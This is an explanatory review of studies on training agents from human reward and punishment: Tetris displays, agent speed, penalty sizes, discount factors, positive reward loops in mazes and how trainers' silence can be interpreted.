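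The researchers recruited 70 people and randomly divided them into three groups. They excluded 19 who never started training or who used the wrong ID when they returned, leaving 51. The control group saw the game with the usual blue and red flashes. The performance group also saw a bar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game so far. The uncertainty group saw a similar graph, with a bar for each piece showing how unfamiliar the agent's situation was.

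The height of the uncertainty bar was

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current state to the three most similar states in which the agent had received feedback. If these distances are 2, 4 and 6, U is 3.2. Once the trainer gives feedback on the current state, that state becomes its own nearest neighbour, the distances become 0, 2 and 4, and U falls to 1.2. It falls by the same amount whether the feedback is right or wrong.

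The percentages in the table are differences from the control group.

| | Control | Performance shown | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | – | +220% | +128% |
| Pieces placed during training | – | +565% | +274% |
| Feedback presses | – | +165% | +390% |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both displays kept people training longer and led to more feedback. Li and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which are more lenient because they test for a difference in only one direction. With two-tailed tests, the p-value for the extra presses would be about 0.03 in the uncertainty group and 0.07 in the performance group, so the evidence is stronger for the uncertainty display.

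Trainers in the performance group watched more than six times as many pieces as the control group but gave less than three times as many presses, so their rate per piece was about 60 per cent lower. The uncertainty group's rate was about 30 per cent higher than the control group's. Seeing the agent's scores apparently led people to keep training for longer, and seeing its uncertainty led them to give feedback more often.

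The agents' final performance did not differ significantly from the control group's in either the performance group (p = 0.27) or the uncertainty group (p = 0.24). The first p-value implies a standard error of about 500 lines, so the true effect of showing performance could plausibly range from 700 fewer lines per game to 1,300 more. The article's abstract nevertheless states that performance increased when trainers could see it.

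### Do people improve the number they see?

Li and colleagues explained their results with the management maxim "you get what you measure". People who see a measurement try to improve it and neglect other goals. On this account, trainers who saw scores tried to improve the agent's play, while those who saw an uncertainty bar pressed keys to lower it.

To check this, the researchers looked at which boards received feedback. They reduced the 46 features that described each board to two dimensions. One mostly reflected the height of the stack, and the other reflected its shape, from high in the middle to high at the sides. During the first 600 pieces, the three groups gave feedback on similar boards. After that, the performance group concentrated on fairly level stacks, while the uncertainty group gave feedback on a much wider range, including many stacks that were high in the middle. Li and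 colleagues suspected that feedback on such stacks taught the agent little. Within the uncertainty group, trainers whose feedback was more concentrated also had better agents.

However, how well the agents played could equally explain the pattern. Trainers can only give feedback on the boards they see, and a weak agent builds more misshapen stacks than a strong one. A fairer comparison would show all three groups the same recorded games, so that any difference in where they pressed had to come from the display.

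The longer report on the experiment, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), added a simulation of trainers who give poor feedback just to lower the uncertainty bar. It showed that such feedback could reduce uncertainty without improving the agent's play. The explanation is therefore possible, but the simulation cannot establish that the real trainers behaved this way.

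Thirty-eight people also completed a personality questionnaire. The researchers had expected competitive people to respond most to the performance display, but they found no significant link between competitiveness and either feedback or the agent's performance. They had also expected empathetic people to respond well to an agent that showed its uncertainty, but among trainers who saw that uncertainty, the more empathetic ones had worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Perhaps these trainers were the most eager to help an agent that seemed confused. But the researchers calculated 24 correlations, and this one would not remain significant after a strict correction for that number.

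The two graphs also differed in how quickly they changed. A single press lowered the uncertainty bar by the time the piece landed, while better scores took many pieces to appear. People may press more simply because something on the screen reacts to each press. An experimenter could test this with an unlabeled bar that responds to presses. A bar that falls only when the feedback is accurate could test the maxim that people work to improve whatever a display measures. Until then, the experiment is fair evidence that a display changes how much feedback people give, and weak evidence for the maxim. A designer should still avoid showing a number that bad feedback can improve.

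### Competing with other trainers

The same researchers next added competition between trainers. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) had 85 people train Tetris agents through Facebook. The first group used the plain display, and the second saw their own agents' past performance. The third group also had a leaderboard that ranked their agents against those of friends and all other users. The fourth group had the leaderboard and received notifications about their ranking when they were away from the game.

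Trainers in the two leaderboard groups trained for longer and gave feedback on more pieces than the other groups, and their agents played better on average. Trainers in the second group already saw their own scores, so having a score to improve cannot fully explain the extra training. Comparison with other people seems to have motivated trainers further.

The researchers used mouse movements over the leaderboard's tabs to estimate how often people looked at it. More than half of the trainers with a leaderboard moved the pointer there at least once, and those who moved it there more often tended to have better agents (r = 0.72 without notifications and 0.67 with them). Checking the ranking may have motivated them, but people who train for longer also have more chances to look, and people with good agents have more reason to look.

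Notifications raised the average training time but lowered the median, so the increase came from a minority who trained for a very long time. The 2014 paper reports that notifications did not improve the agents further. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), the journal article on the 85-person study, reports that they did. It also evaluates the agents by a scoring system that trainers might have been trying to maximise, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The benefit of notifications is therefore uncertain, but both accounts agree that the leaderboard was beneficial.

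A leaderboard can also change the form of feedback. In the group's later museum study, it made trainers' faces more expressive.

### How fast the agent moves

An agent's speed determines how long the trainer has to see an action, judge it and respond. In the 2013 Tetris experiment, trainers could change how fast the pieces fell. The performance group spent about three times as long training as the control group but watched more than six times as many pieces, so its games ran about twice as fast on average. Trainers may have sped the game up once the agent no longer needed much correction.

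In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) let the program set the speed of virtual dogs. Sixty online workers each trained two dogs to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" by rewarding and punishing their moves. The program used this feedback to work out which task the trainer had in mind. A fast dog moved every 0.5 seconds and a slow one every 2 seconds. An adaptive dog moved quickly when the program was confident about the next move and slowly when it was not.

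The program measured its uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the probability that action a is the best one. It then set the time between moves, in seconds, to

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5))).

If one action has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, H is about 0.33 and the dog moves after 0.7 seconds. If two actions are equally likely, H is about 0.69 and the dog waits 1.8 seconds. Peng and colleagues chose this curve after 45 people had tried three rules. More of them trained the dog successfully with this curve than with a straight line, and training took less time than with a rule that switched abruptly between fast and slow.

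In the main experiment, the adaptive dog learned in significantly less time than the slow dog, with a similar number of moves. It needed significantly fewer moves than the fast dog, but their training times did not differ significantly. The three dogs also did not differ significantly in how often training succeeded. An agent that needs fewer moves makes fewer mistakes while learning, which matters for a robot that can damage itself or its surroundings.

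Peng and colleagues overstated their results when they concluded that the adaptive dog "dominates" the others. In two of the three environments, the fast dog took the least time on average and received about as much feedback as the adaptive one. The adaptive dog is better described as a good compromise between speed and the number of moves.

The fast dog may also have moved too quickly for people to rate accurately. Peng and colleagues chose its speed with reference to a study in which average response times ranged from 0.54 to 1.09 seconds. With a new move every half second, responses that slow arrive during the next move or the one after it. Unless the program corrects for this, it will credit the feedback to the wrong move, and the dog will need more moves to learn.

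Trainers rewarded or punished a larger share of the adaptive dog's moves when it was going slowly, as intended. One trainer found the slower pace less stressful because it left time to decide. Trainers may have responded more because they had up to four times as long to press a key, or because the dog's uncertain moves were more often wrong and so called for feedback. Testing a dog that slowed down at random moments would distinguish between the two explanations.

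Half of the adaptive dogs came with an explanation that the dog's behaviour depended on its confidence. Trainers who had read it gave significantly more feedback, but their dogs did about as well as the others in success rate, time and number of moves. Similarly, in the Tetris experiment, people who saw the agent's uncertainty gave far more feedback but did not train better agents.

Among trainers with a preference, 73 per cent chose the constant dog over the one whose speed changed, saying that it was easier to predict or control. The adaptive dog was more popular with people who understood why its speed changed (40 per cent, against 22 per cent of those who did not) and with those whose other dog had been the fast one rather than the slow one (37 per cent against 13 per cent), but neither difference was significant. Efficiency may matter more than trainers' preferences in a short paid task.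 But the owner of a household robot can stop teaching it at any time, so a pace that people find unpredictable could lose more feedback than it gains.

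## Choosing the numbers: +1, −1 and larger penalties

With two keys, the usual reward mapping is +1 for reward and −1 for punishment. Knox and Stone used these values in all their maze experiments and called them an intuitive choice, "though not infallible". They noted that four other projects had used similar ones.

Intuition and precedent are good reasons to use equal values as a convention, but they don't show that a punishment should count exactly as much as a reward. With equal values, one punishment cancels one reward, so if trainers give many more rewards than punishments, most of what the agent does will have a positive total. An agent that adds up reward over time may then gain more by continuing than by finishing the task.

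### More reward than punishment

In an early study by Thomaz and colleagues, the 18 players of Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game, could set each reward anywhere from −1 to 1. On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Most players (16 of the 18, according to Knox and Stone) already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. The researchers had first assumed that people had more to praise as the robot improved.

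Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may stop punishing it because punishment seems to have no effect, since this kind of robot does not react visibly to a single reward. The researchers planned to make the effect of punishment more visible by having the robot undo its last action, such as by putting down an object it had just picked up.

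The bias was even more consistent among people who trained TAMER agents. Knox and Stone added up the rewards from 27 Tetris trainers and 19 mountain car trainers. Of these 46 people, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers with especially weak agents were positive on balance. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports these eight as 17 per cent of the Tetris trainers, but they were 30 per cent. The lower figure apparently comes from dividing by all 46 people.

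A high share of positive feedback can be appropriate, since an agent that plays well deserves it. The share also depends on the agent. Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to train maze robots with different discount factors (γ). All ten trainers of the myopic robot gave mostly positive reward, as did five of the eight who trained robots with γ = 0.7, but most of those who trained robots with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. Trainers therefore adjust their feedback to the behaviour they see, so a designer cannot assume that 70 per cent of presses will be positive whatever the agent does.

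### How a loop can be worth more than the goal

Suppose a robot in a maze steps to the next cell, closer to the goal, and the trainer gives the move +1. The robot has never stepped back, so its reward model predicts roughly 0 for doing so. Stepping forward and back then appears to earn +1 every two steps, or 0.5 per step, and the robot can repeat it forever. Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit.

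If the robot tries this loop, the trainer will probably punish the backward step. One press at −1 brings the total to 0, but an extra reward press for the forward step makes it positive again. To keep every possible loop from having a positive total, the trainer would have to punish the wrong moves in each one at least as much as they reward the right ones. Knox and Stone thought this might be "severely unnatural" for a person.

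A loop that earns an average of r per step is worth approximately

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

to an agent that repeats it for ever. With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. Reaching the goal in n moves that each earn +1 is worth (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ), because the reward stops when the episode ends. The table compares the loop with the 19-move route through Knox and Stone's maze, for a trainer who rewards every move once.

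| Discount factor γ | Loop averaging 0.5 per step | Direct route, 19 moves at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 |
| 1 | No upper limit | 19 |

With γ up to 0.9, the direct route is worth more than the loop. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth nearly three times as much as the direct route, even though the trainer has rewarded every correct move. In principle, the trainer could make up the difference by giving the last move a reward of about 40 instead of 1, but that would take about 40 key presses in a step that lasts 0.8 seconds. With γ = 1, no reward at the goal would be large enough.

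Praise for good moves makes this worse because it raises the value of staying in the maze, while reaching the goal ends any further reward. Knox and Stone first connected the problem to human trainers in 2012, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Researchers who write reward formulas had known about it since the late 1990s, but they can correct a formula before training starts. With human reward, the designer does not know in advance what the trainer will press.

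### Making punishment count for more

An obvious remedy is to keep reward at +1 and make punishment worth −c, where c > 1. Knox and Stone did not vary the size of the penalty, so the figures below are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

If a share p of the presses is positive, the average press is worth

p − (1 − p)c,

which is negative when c is greater than p / (1 − p). With the 69.8 per cent from the kitchen study, c must exceed 0.698 / 0.302, or about 2.3. This is only a rough guide, since people in that study chose the size of each reward, and the percentage counts rewards without regard to size.

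The average over a session is also a poor guide to the total reward from a particular loop. If a robot steps back and forth and the trainer always rewards one move and punishes the other, any penalty c above 1 gives the loop a negative total reward. If the robot walks round a block and the trainer rewards three moves and punishes the fourth, c must exceed 3. If the trainer never presses the punishment key during a loop, changing c has no effect on that loop's total.

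Knox and Stone's maze data suggest that a penalty of 2.3 would often be too small. They found positive circuits even among trainers who had given more negative than positive reward. The only trainers without them had given less than 0.63 points of positive reward per negative point. A trainer with 69.8 per cent positive presses gives 2.3 positive points per negative point, so the penalty would have to be about 3.7 to bring that ratio down to 0.63. Even that would not guarantee success, because the robot can exploit a single positive circuit. Trainers might also punish less once they saw how strongly the robot reacted.

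### Larger penalties and myopic agents

For a myopic agent, loops are harmless because it never adds up future reward. A larger penalty affects it in another way. Suppose the agent predicts the reward for an action by averaging its past labels, and predicts 0 for an action it has not tried. If a share q of the presses for an action is positive, the prediction is q − (1 − q)c. The action stays more attractive than an untried one only if

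q > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, more than half of the presses must be positive. The threshold rises to 67 per cent with c = 2, 75 per cent with c = 3 and 83 per cent with c = 5.

This matters because some punishments reach the wrong action. Suppose the trainer approves of an action every time, but late presses meant for other moves make 20 per cent of the action's feedback negative. The agent will predict 0.6 for the action if c = 1 and 0.2 if c = 3. If c = 5, it will predict −0.2 and drop a good action for one it has never tried. Nexi's program reduced this risk by shrinking the labels towards zero.

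A heavier penalty makes a myopic agent abandon a merely passable action sooner, which is useful when trainers are reluctant to punish. Once the agent has tried every action in a state, though, the penalty c no longer affects its choice. The prediction for an action can be written as (1 + c)q − c, where q is the action's share of positive presses. This rises with q whatever the penalty, so the action with the largest share of positive presses always has the highest prediction. A designer who only wants more exploration could get a similar effect by raising the prediction for untried actions, without making mistimed punishments more damaging.

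### Scaling and shifting the rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's return by that number. The best behaviour is therefore the same whether the keys are worth +10 and −10 or +1 and −1. But a program may learn differently with the larger numbers if the designer tuned its other settings for the smaller ones.

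Adding a constant k to the reward for every step is different. In a continuing task with γ below 1, it adds k / (1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their order stays the same. In an episodic task, it adds

k(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

to an episode of T steps. For any γ above 0, this amount grows with the length of the episode. A positive constant thus favours policies that delay the end, and a negative one favours policies that reach it soon. A generous trainer has much the same effect as a positive constant.

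A designer could therefore sometimes fix an episodic task by subtracting a constant from every reward. In the maze example with γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 at every step lowers the value of the loop from 50 to −50 and that of the direct route from 17.4 to 0, which makes going straight to the goal the better choice.

Suppose there is also a pit five moves from the start that ends the episode, and the trainer gives −1 for each move towards it. If the designer subtracts 2 from every step, the 19 moves to the goal earn −1 each, for a discounted total of −17.4. The five moves to the pit earn −3 each, for a total of −14.7, so the robot gets a higher total by jumping into the pit. The goal is the best choice only if the designer subtracts between about 0.4 and 1.8. Those limits depend on the layout of the maze and on the trainer's habits, which the designer may not know.

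A larger penalty can amount to the same kind of shift. If a trainer presses one key exactly once at every step, changing the values from +1 and −1 to +1 and −3 is equivalent to doubling every reward and then subtracting 1. In a continuing task, this would not change the best policy. A step without a press stays at 0 regardless of what the trainer meant, so penalty size matters when some steps receive no press. It also matters when some steps receive several presses, when the task can end, or when the agent compares its options with untried ones.

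### Why all-negative reward is no general cure

The most extreme remedy is to make every reward negative. No loop can then have a positive total, and in a maze where only the goal ends the episode, the best policy is to reach it in as few moves as possible. Knox and Stone rejected this option because the designer would have to know beforehand that every way of ending the task is a success. It would also stop the trainer from deciding which endings are good.

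Many tasks can fail sooner than they can succeed, as when a car crashes on the first street of a long journey. If every move loses 1 point and γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 19 moves loses 17.4 discounted points, while one that falls into a pit five moves away loses 4.9. To make the pit the worse choice, the trainer would have to punish the final step into it about 14 times.

Keeping reward positive and making only the penalty very large has a similar weakness, because trainers make mistakes. Suppose that 30 per cent of the presses on the way to the goal are wrongly negative, and 70 per cent of those on the way to the pit are rightly negative. With one press per move, the robot receives about 5.7 punishments on the 19-move route to the goal and only 3.5 on the five-move route to the pit. Ignoring discounting, the pit becomes the better choice once the penalty c exceeds about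 5.4, because the extra punishments on the way to the goal then outweigh the extra rewards.

A penalty of 2 or 3 would avoid that failure, so the argument is only against very heavy penalties. However, a penalty large enough to remove all the positive circuits in one maze may make failure attractive in another.

### Nineteen reward models and fifteen discount factors

A designer can leave the numbers alone and change how the agent uses them. Knox and Stone ran six experiments on this, starting with data from their 2009 mountain car study. They fitted a reward model to each of 19 trainers' button presses and had a new program learn from each model without further human feedback. They repeated this with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. The program had 4,000 attempts to learn, and each attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

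With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top during the last 500 attempts. With γ = 0.99, 18 models did. With all 19 models, the program collected more human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though it did worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched the agents learning from five of the models at γ = 1 and saw each one travel in circuits. The cars often performed well at first and then quickly got worse, as one would expect if the program had to discover the rewarding circuit.

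This experiment isolates the effect of the discount factor by keeping the human reward fixed. But people had given that reward to TAMER agents, which are myopic. Someone training a far-sighted car might have noticed it going back and forth and punished it more.

### Training the maze robot with different discount factors

Knox and Stone therefore had people train maze robots that used different discount factors from the beginning. The robots used VI-TAMER, the version of TAMER that plans ahead. The maze was episodic, and training stopped after the robot reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with seven to ten for each of the five discount factors.

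Success became less common as γ rose. A significantly larger share of robots reached the goal five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.44).

The balance of reward and punishment supports positive circuits as the explanation. Within each group, every robot that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any robot that did. If trainers were merely reacting to performance, the failing robots should have received more punishment. The ratio that separated failing robots from successful ones also fell as γ rose.

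Knox and Stone also searched each trainer's final reward model for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83 per cent. With these 35 models, the robots would have avoided the goal if they had planned with γ = 1. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) gives the figure as 66.7 per cent, but that is the share of trainers who gave mostly positive reward.

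Positive circuits arise easily, as the 83 per cent figure shows, but each one did not necessarily ruin a training session. With a lower γ, a small loop may be worth less than the goal. A robot that has learned to reach the goal may also have a positive circuit in a part of the maze it no longer visits.

### Sending the robot back to the start

The next experiment used the continuing version of the maze, in which the robot returns to the start after reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, the loop from the earlier example is still worth 50, but a robot that earns +1 on every move to the goal can keep repeating the route, which is worth 1 / 0.01 = 100. The correct route is now one of the maze's positive circuits, and the trainer only has to make it worth more than the others.

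Knox and Stone recruited 25 people for each discount factor, and 107 remained after exclusions. Success no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. The robots with γ = 0.99 had the highest success rate, but only their advantage over the robots with γ = 1 approached significance (p = 0.057). With γ at 0.9 or below, the more successful robots had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward, the reverse of the pattern in the episodic maze.

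The two mazes were tested in separate experiments with different participants, so some of the change could be due to who took part. The two versions are identical for a robot with γ = 0, yet its success rate was somewhat lower in the second experiment, which used the continuing version. That difference was not significant, and it cannot explain why far-sighted robots did better in the continuing version, because it is in the opposite direction.

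Knox and Stone then tested what the successful robots had learned. They started each one from ten different cells off the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited, and gave it up to 100 steps to find the goal each time. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful robots found it from all ten cells. Robots trained with lower discount factors did so less often.

In a harder test, the researchers blocked the shortest route two cells before the goal. The trainers had given no feedback about the obstacle, so the researchers set the predicted reward for moving into it to 0. The robot again had 100 steps to find another route.

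| Discount factor | Robots that had learned the task | Of these, robots that got past the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 19 of 23 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 12 of 23 | 1 of 12 |

No robot with γ below 0.9 succeeded. An exact test on the counts for 0.9 and 0.99 gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the advantage of γ = 0.99 is probably not due to chance. This result fits the idea that a far-sighted agent can learn where the goal is.

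Even so, ten of the 19 robots failed. Many trainers may have just rewarded each correct move, from which a robot could learn the route but not that the last cell matters. The programmers had also given the planner the rules of movement in the maze, so it did not have to learn where each move led. An agent without that knowledge would need to explore before it could plan a detour.

### Agents that plan only around themselves

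VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times in each step. This is impossible in a task with millions of states, where programs usually concentrate on states near the agent. Knox and Stone built a version that did this by simulating routes of up to 40 steps from the robot's current position and updating only the values along them. They compared it with the original in the continuing maze, using γ = 0.99 for both.

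The version with local updates took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the original (p < 0.0001), and was far less likely to reach it ten times.

Knox and Stone suspected that positive reward was again responsible. Every cell started with a value of 0. When trainers gave mostly positive reward, the cells around the robot rose above 0, while distant cells that the program had not updated stayed at 0. The robot therefore tended to return to familiar places. It could not learn the value of the cells near the goal without going there, and trainers could not reward moves that it never made. Maps of the learned values supported this explanation, showing that cells far from the robot's path had often received no updates.

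A higher starting value for unfamiliar actions would encourage the robot to explore. If the value is too high, however, the robot will keep trying things the trainer has already discouraged and will seem unable to learn. In 2013, Knox and Stone ruled out such optimistic starting values for complex tasks, but a year later they suggested that a mildly optimistic value, or one equal to the average reward, might work. A larger penalty would also make familiar places less attractive relative to unfamiliar ones, though they tested neither remedy.

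Making the task continuing did not clearly help robots with local updates. Their success was similar in the episodic and continuing versions (all p-values above 0.49). Among robots that had completed a perfect run early on, 7 of 9 later relapsed in the episodic version and 4 of 11 in the continuing one, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone thought trainers might praise a robot more after a perfect run. In an episodic task, that extra praise gives the robot more reason to stay away from the goal.

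They also replayed the 19 mountain car models with the task made continuing, and here the change did help. The car reached the top sooner than in the episodic version at every γ of 0.3 or more, by about 5 steps per attempt at 0.3 and 153 at 0.99. But performance still declined as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The car was fastest at γ = 0.7, taking 8.4 fewer steps than at γ = 0, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). A moderately short-sighted agent may therefore do as well as a fully myopic one.

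### Adding a failure state

The final experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Knox and Stone told trainers to keep the robot out of it. In the episodic version, the pit and the goal both ended the episode, and in the continuing version both returned the robot to the start. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each trainer to a version and to a robot with either full or local updates, all with γ = 0.99. After exclusions, each of the four groups had 14 to 16 people.

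With full updates, robots in the continuing version were more likely to reach the goal ten times (p < 0.0001), completed more episodes (p = 0.002) and reached the goal sooner (p = 0.01). Because the assignment was random, these results are stronger evidence for continuing tasks than the comparison between the two earlier maze experiments.

The robots with full updates in the continuing maze also did better than those with local updates, but less decisively. Knox and Stone report significant advantages in five of six comparisons with the other groups, but one of the five had a p-value of 0.057, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They had expected the pit to increase the benefit of the continuing version for robots with local updates, but it did not.

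In the episodic version, the robots with local updates were worse planners than those with full updates but were more likely to reach the goal ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspected that the robots with local updates were less likely to discover positive circuits. If so, improving an agent's planner without correcting its learning objective can make it worse at its task.

### Myopic agents, continuing tasks and unequal values

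Knox and Stone concluded that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either be myopic or treat the task as continuing. They recommended myopic agents for practical applications because most real tasks are too large for full updates. For research, they thought far-sighted agents in continuing tasks were more promising.

That advice is well supported for their maze and for mountain car, but both are small navigation tasks. Whether it applies also depends on what the trainer means by the feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy if trainers reward only immediate results and leave the agent to work out later consequences. For example, pressing the key only when the robot reaches the goal would work well for a far-sighted robot, but a myopic robot won't learn from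 those presses to approach the goal from farther away.

The recommendation also keeps the keys at +1 and −1. It makes a larger penalty less necessary, because a myopic agent does not loop to collect future reward, and in a continuing task reaching the goal can be worth as much as looping. The case for unequal values is strongest for a far-sighted agent in an episodic task, which Knox and Stone advise against.

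Punishment can also differ from reward in its effect, not just in its size. For example, the undo action that Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal proposed for the kitchen robot would reverse a mistake at once, whereas a larger penalty only makes the robot less likely to repeat it. Their paper *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* starts from their earlier finding that trainers use reward and punishment differently.

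The positivity bias remains a practical concern. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, which used TAMER on a robot, describes the danger of positive circuits and lists making the algorithm more robust as future work. Researchers could first change the value of each recorded punishment to −2, −3 or −5 and train new agents on the results, much as Knox and Stone replayed the mountain car data with different discount factors. That would show how penalty size affects learning from fixed feedback. To find out whether trainers punish less when each penalty is larger, researchers would have to randomly assign people to train live agents with different penalties.

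## Silence, and feedback read as a message

Pressing nothing is a third input on a two-button interface. Designers usually make it worth 0, halfway between a reward (+1) and a punishment (−1). But silence means approval from a trainer who only punishes, and disapproval from one who only rewards. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) that it is unclear what a program should do with a 0. It could keep the action, since 0 is better than −1, or drop it, since another action might have earned +1.

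Suppose a myopic agent has four possible moves and predicts feedback of 0 for any it has not tried. If it tries the right move first, a trainer who only punishes presses no button. The prediction for that move stays at 0, tied with the other three, so the trainer may have to punish all three before the agent settles on the right one. Nexi's program broke ties by repeating its previous action, so with this trainer the robot would keep making the right move. With a trainer who only rewards, the same rule would keep the robot repeating a wrong move.

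### A model of trainers' habits

Loftin and colleagues treat silence as evidence, and let its meaning depend on the trainer. In their model, the trainer first judges whether an action matches the behaviour they want to teach, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If they think the action was right, they stay silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise reward it. If they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punish it. The probability of silence is therefore

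(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right action, and

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong one.

The difference between the two is (1 − 2ε)(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Silence is uninformative when a trainer withholds reward and punishment equally often, and becomes more informative as the gap between those two rates grows.

A trainer who withholds 90 per cent of rewards but only 10 per cent of punishments, and who misjudges one action in 20, has μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

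| Trainer's response | Probability if the action is right | Probability if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Punishment | 0.045 | 0.855 |
| Silence | 0.860 | 0.140 |

If the agent has four possible actions and no other information, each has a 25 per cent chance of being the right one. The agent tries one and the trainer stays silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is right becomes

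(0.25 × 0.86) / (0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.14) = 0.67.

A second silence raises it to 93 per cent. A single reward would have raised it from 25 to 86 per cent, so this trainer's silence is weaker evidence than a reward, but still far from neutral.

For a trainer with the opposite habits, who withholds 10 per cent of rewards and 90 per cent of punishments, one silence lowers the probability from 25 to 5 per cent. A program that assumed the wrong type of trainer would assign rising probability to the actions the trainer disliked, and so do worse than one that ignored silence.

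The program can avoid this by estimating μ⁺ and μ⁻ during training. Once a few presses have established which actions are right in some states, the trainer's silences in those states show what silence probably means elsewhere. This estimate does not work if the trainer hardly presses anything. Loftin et al. (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, tested two algorithms that account for the trainer's strategy. With human trainers, both learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number. They were tested on a simple task in which the agent's choice did not affect the situation it faced next, but simulated trainers gave similar results in tasks with several dependent steps.

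### How people use reward, punishment and silence

To find out which habits are common, Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran to one of the four sides. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and pressed another button when they thought it was trained. The researchers classed trainers who rewarded more than half of the dog's correct actions as rewarders, and those who punished more than half of its wrong ones as punishers.

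The first two studies had 105 participants, some recruited from online communities for dog trainers. In the third study, 211 paid online workers trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Many people trained more than one agent, so the table counts sessions.

| Trainer's habit | Likely meaning of silence | First two studies | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | Unclear | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
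| Mostly only rewards | The action was wrong | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Mostly only punishes | The action was right | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Rarely does either | Unclear | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Trainers approved by staying silent in only 10 of the 746 sessions. Trainers who mostly gave only rewards were far more common, which fits the positivity bias. Based on these figures, a designer who had to give silence one fixed meaning would do better to treat it as mild disapproval.

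However, the split between the two common habits varied greatly between studies. Many dog trainers believe in using only rewards, and in the first study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to train that way. The third study offered a bonus if the agent learned well, and the researchers dropped sessions in which the agent got less than half of its actions right. Both could have raised the share of people who gave plenty of feedback. Trainers' habits did not differ significantly with the agent's appearance, either between the dog and the robot or between the snake and the arrow.

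These differences are a problem for algorithms that assume every trainer gives feedback in the same way. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) also criticise this assumption in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. One person's habits can also change within a session. In the first study, the trainer ended 15 per cent of sessions with a different habit from the one they started with, most often because they had begun to punish as well as reward.

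In the first two studies, about 8.5 per cent of trainers' button presses contradicted the correct behaviour, compared with 3.4 per cent among the online workers who trained the dog and the robot. One participant reported mixing up the buttons at first, and another had trouble with timing, which the model does not cover.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

A simpler way to treat feedback as evidence is policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013). It is meant for agents that also receive programmed rewards, such as points in a game. The trainer labels actions right or wrong, and the program never turns these labels into reward. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a state, the probability that the action is good is

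C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.7, one "right" label gives 70 per cent, two give 84 per cent, and one "wrong" label gives 30 per cent. An action without labels stays at 50 per cent.

The agent multiplies this by the probability its own experience would give the action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that experience alone would lead it to go left with probability 0.4, right with 0.3, up with 0.2 and down with 0.1. The trainer has labelled left as wrong once and right as correct once. The products are 0.12, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.05, and after rescaling the agent goes right 44 per cent of the time and left 25 per cent. The feedback has changed the agent's most likely move from left to right, but enough experience in favour of going left could still change it back.

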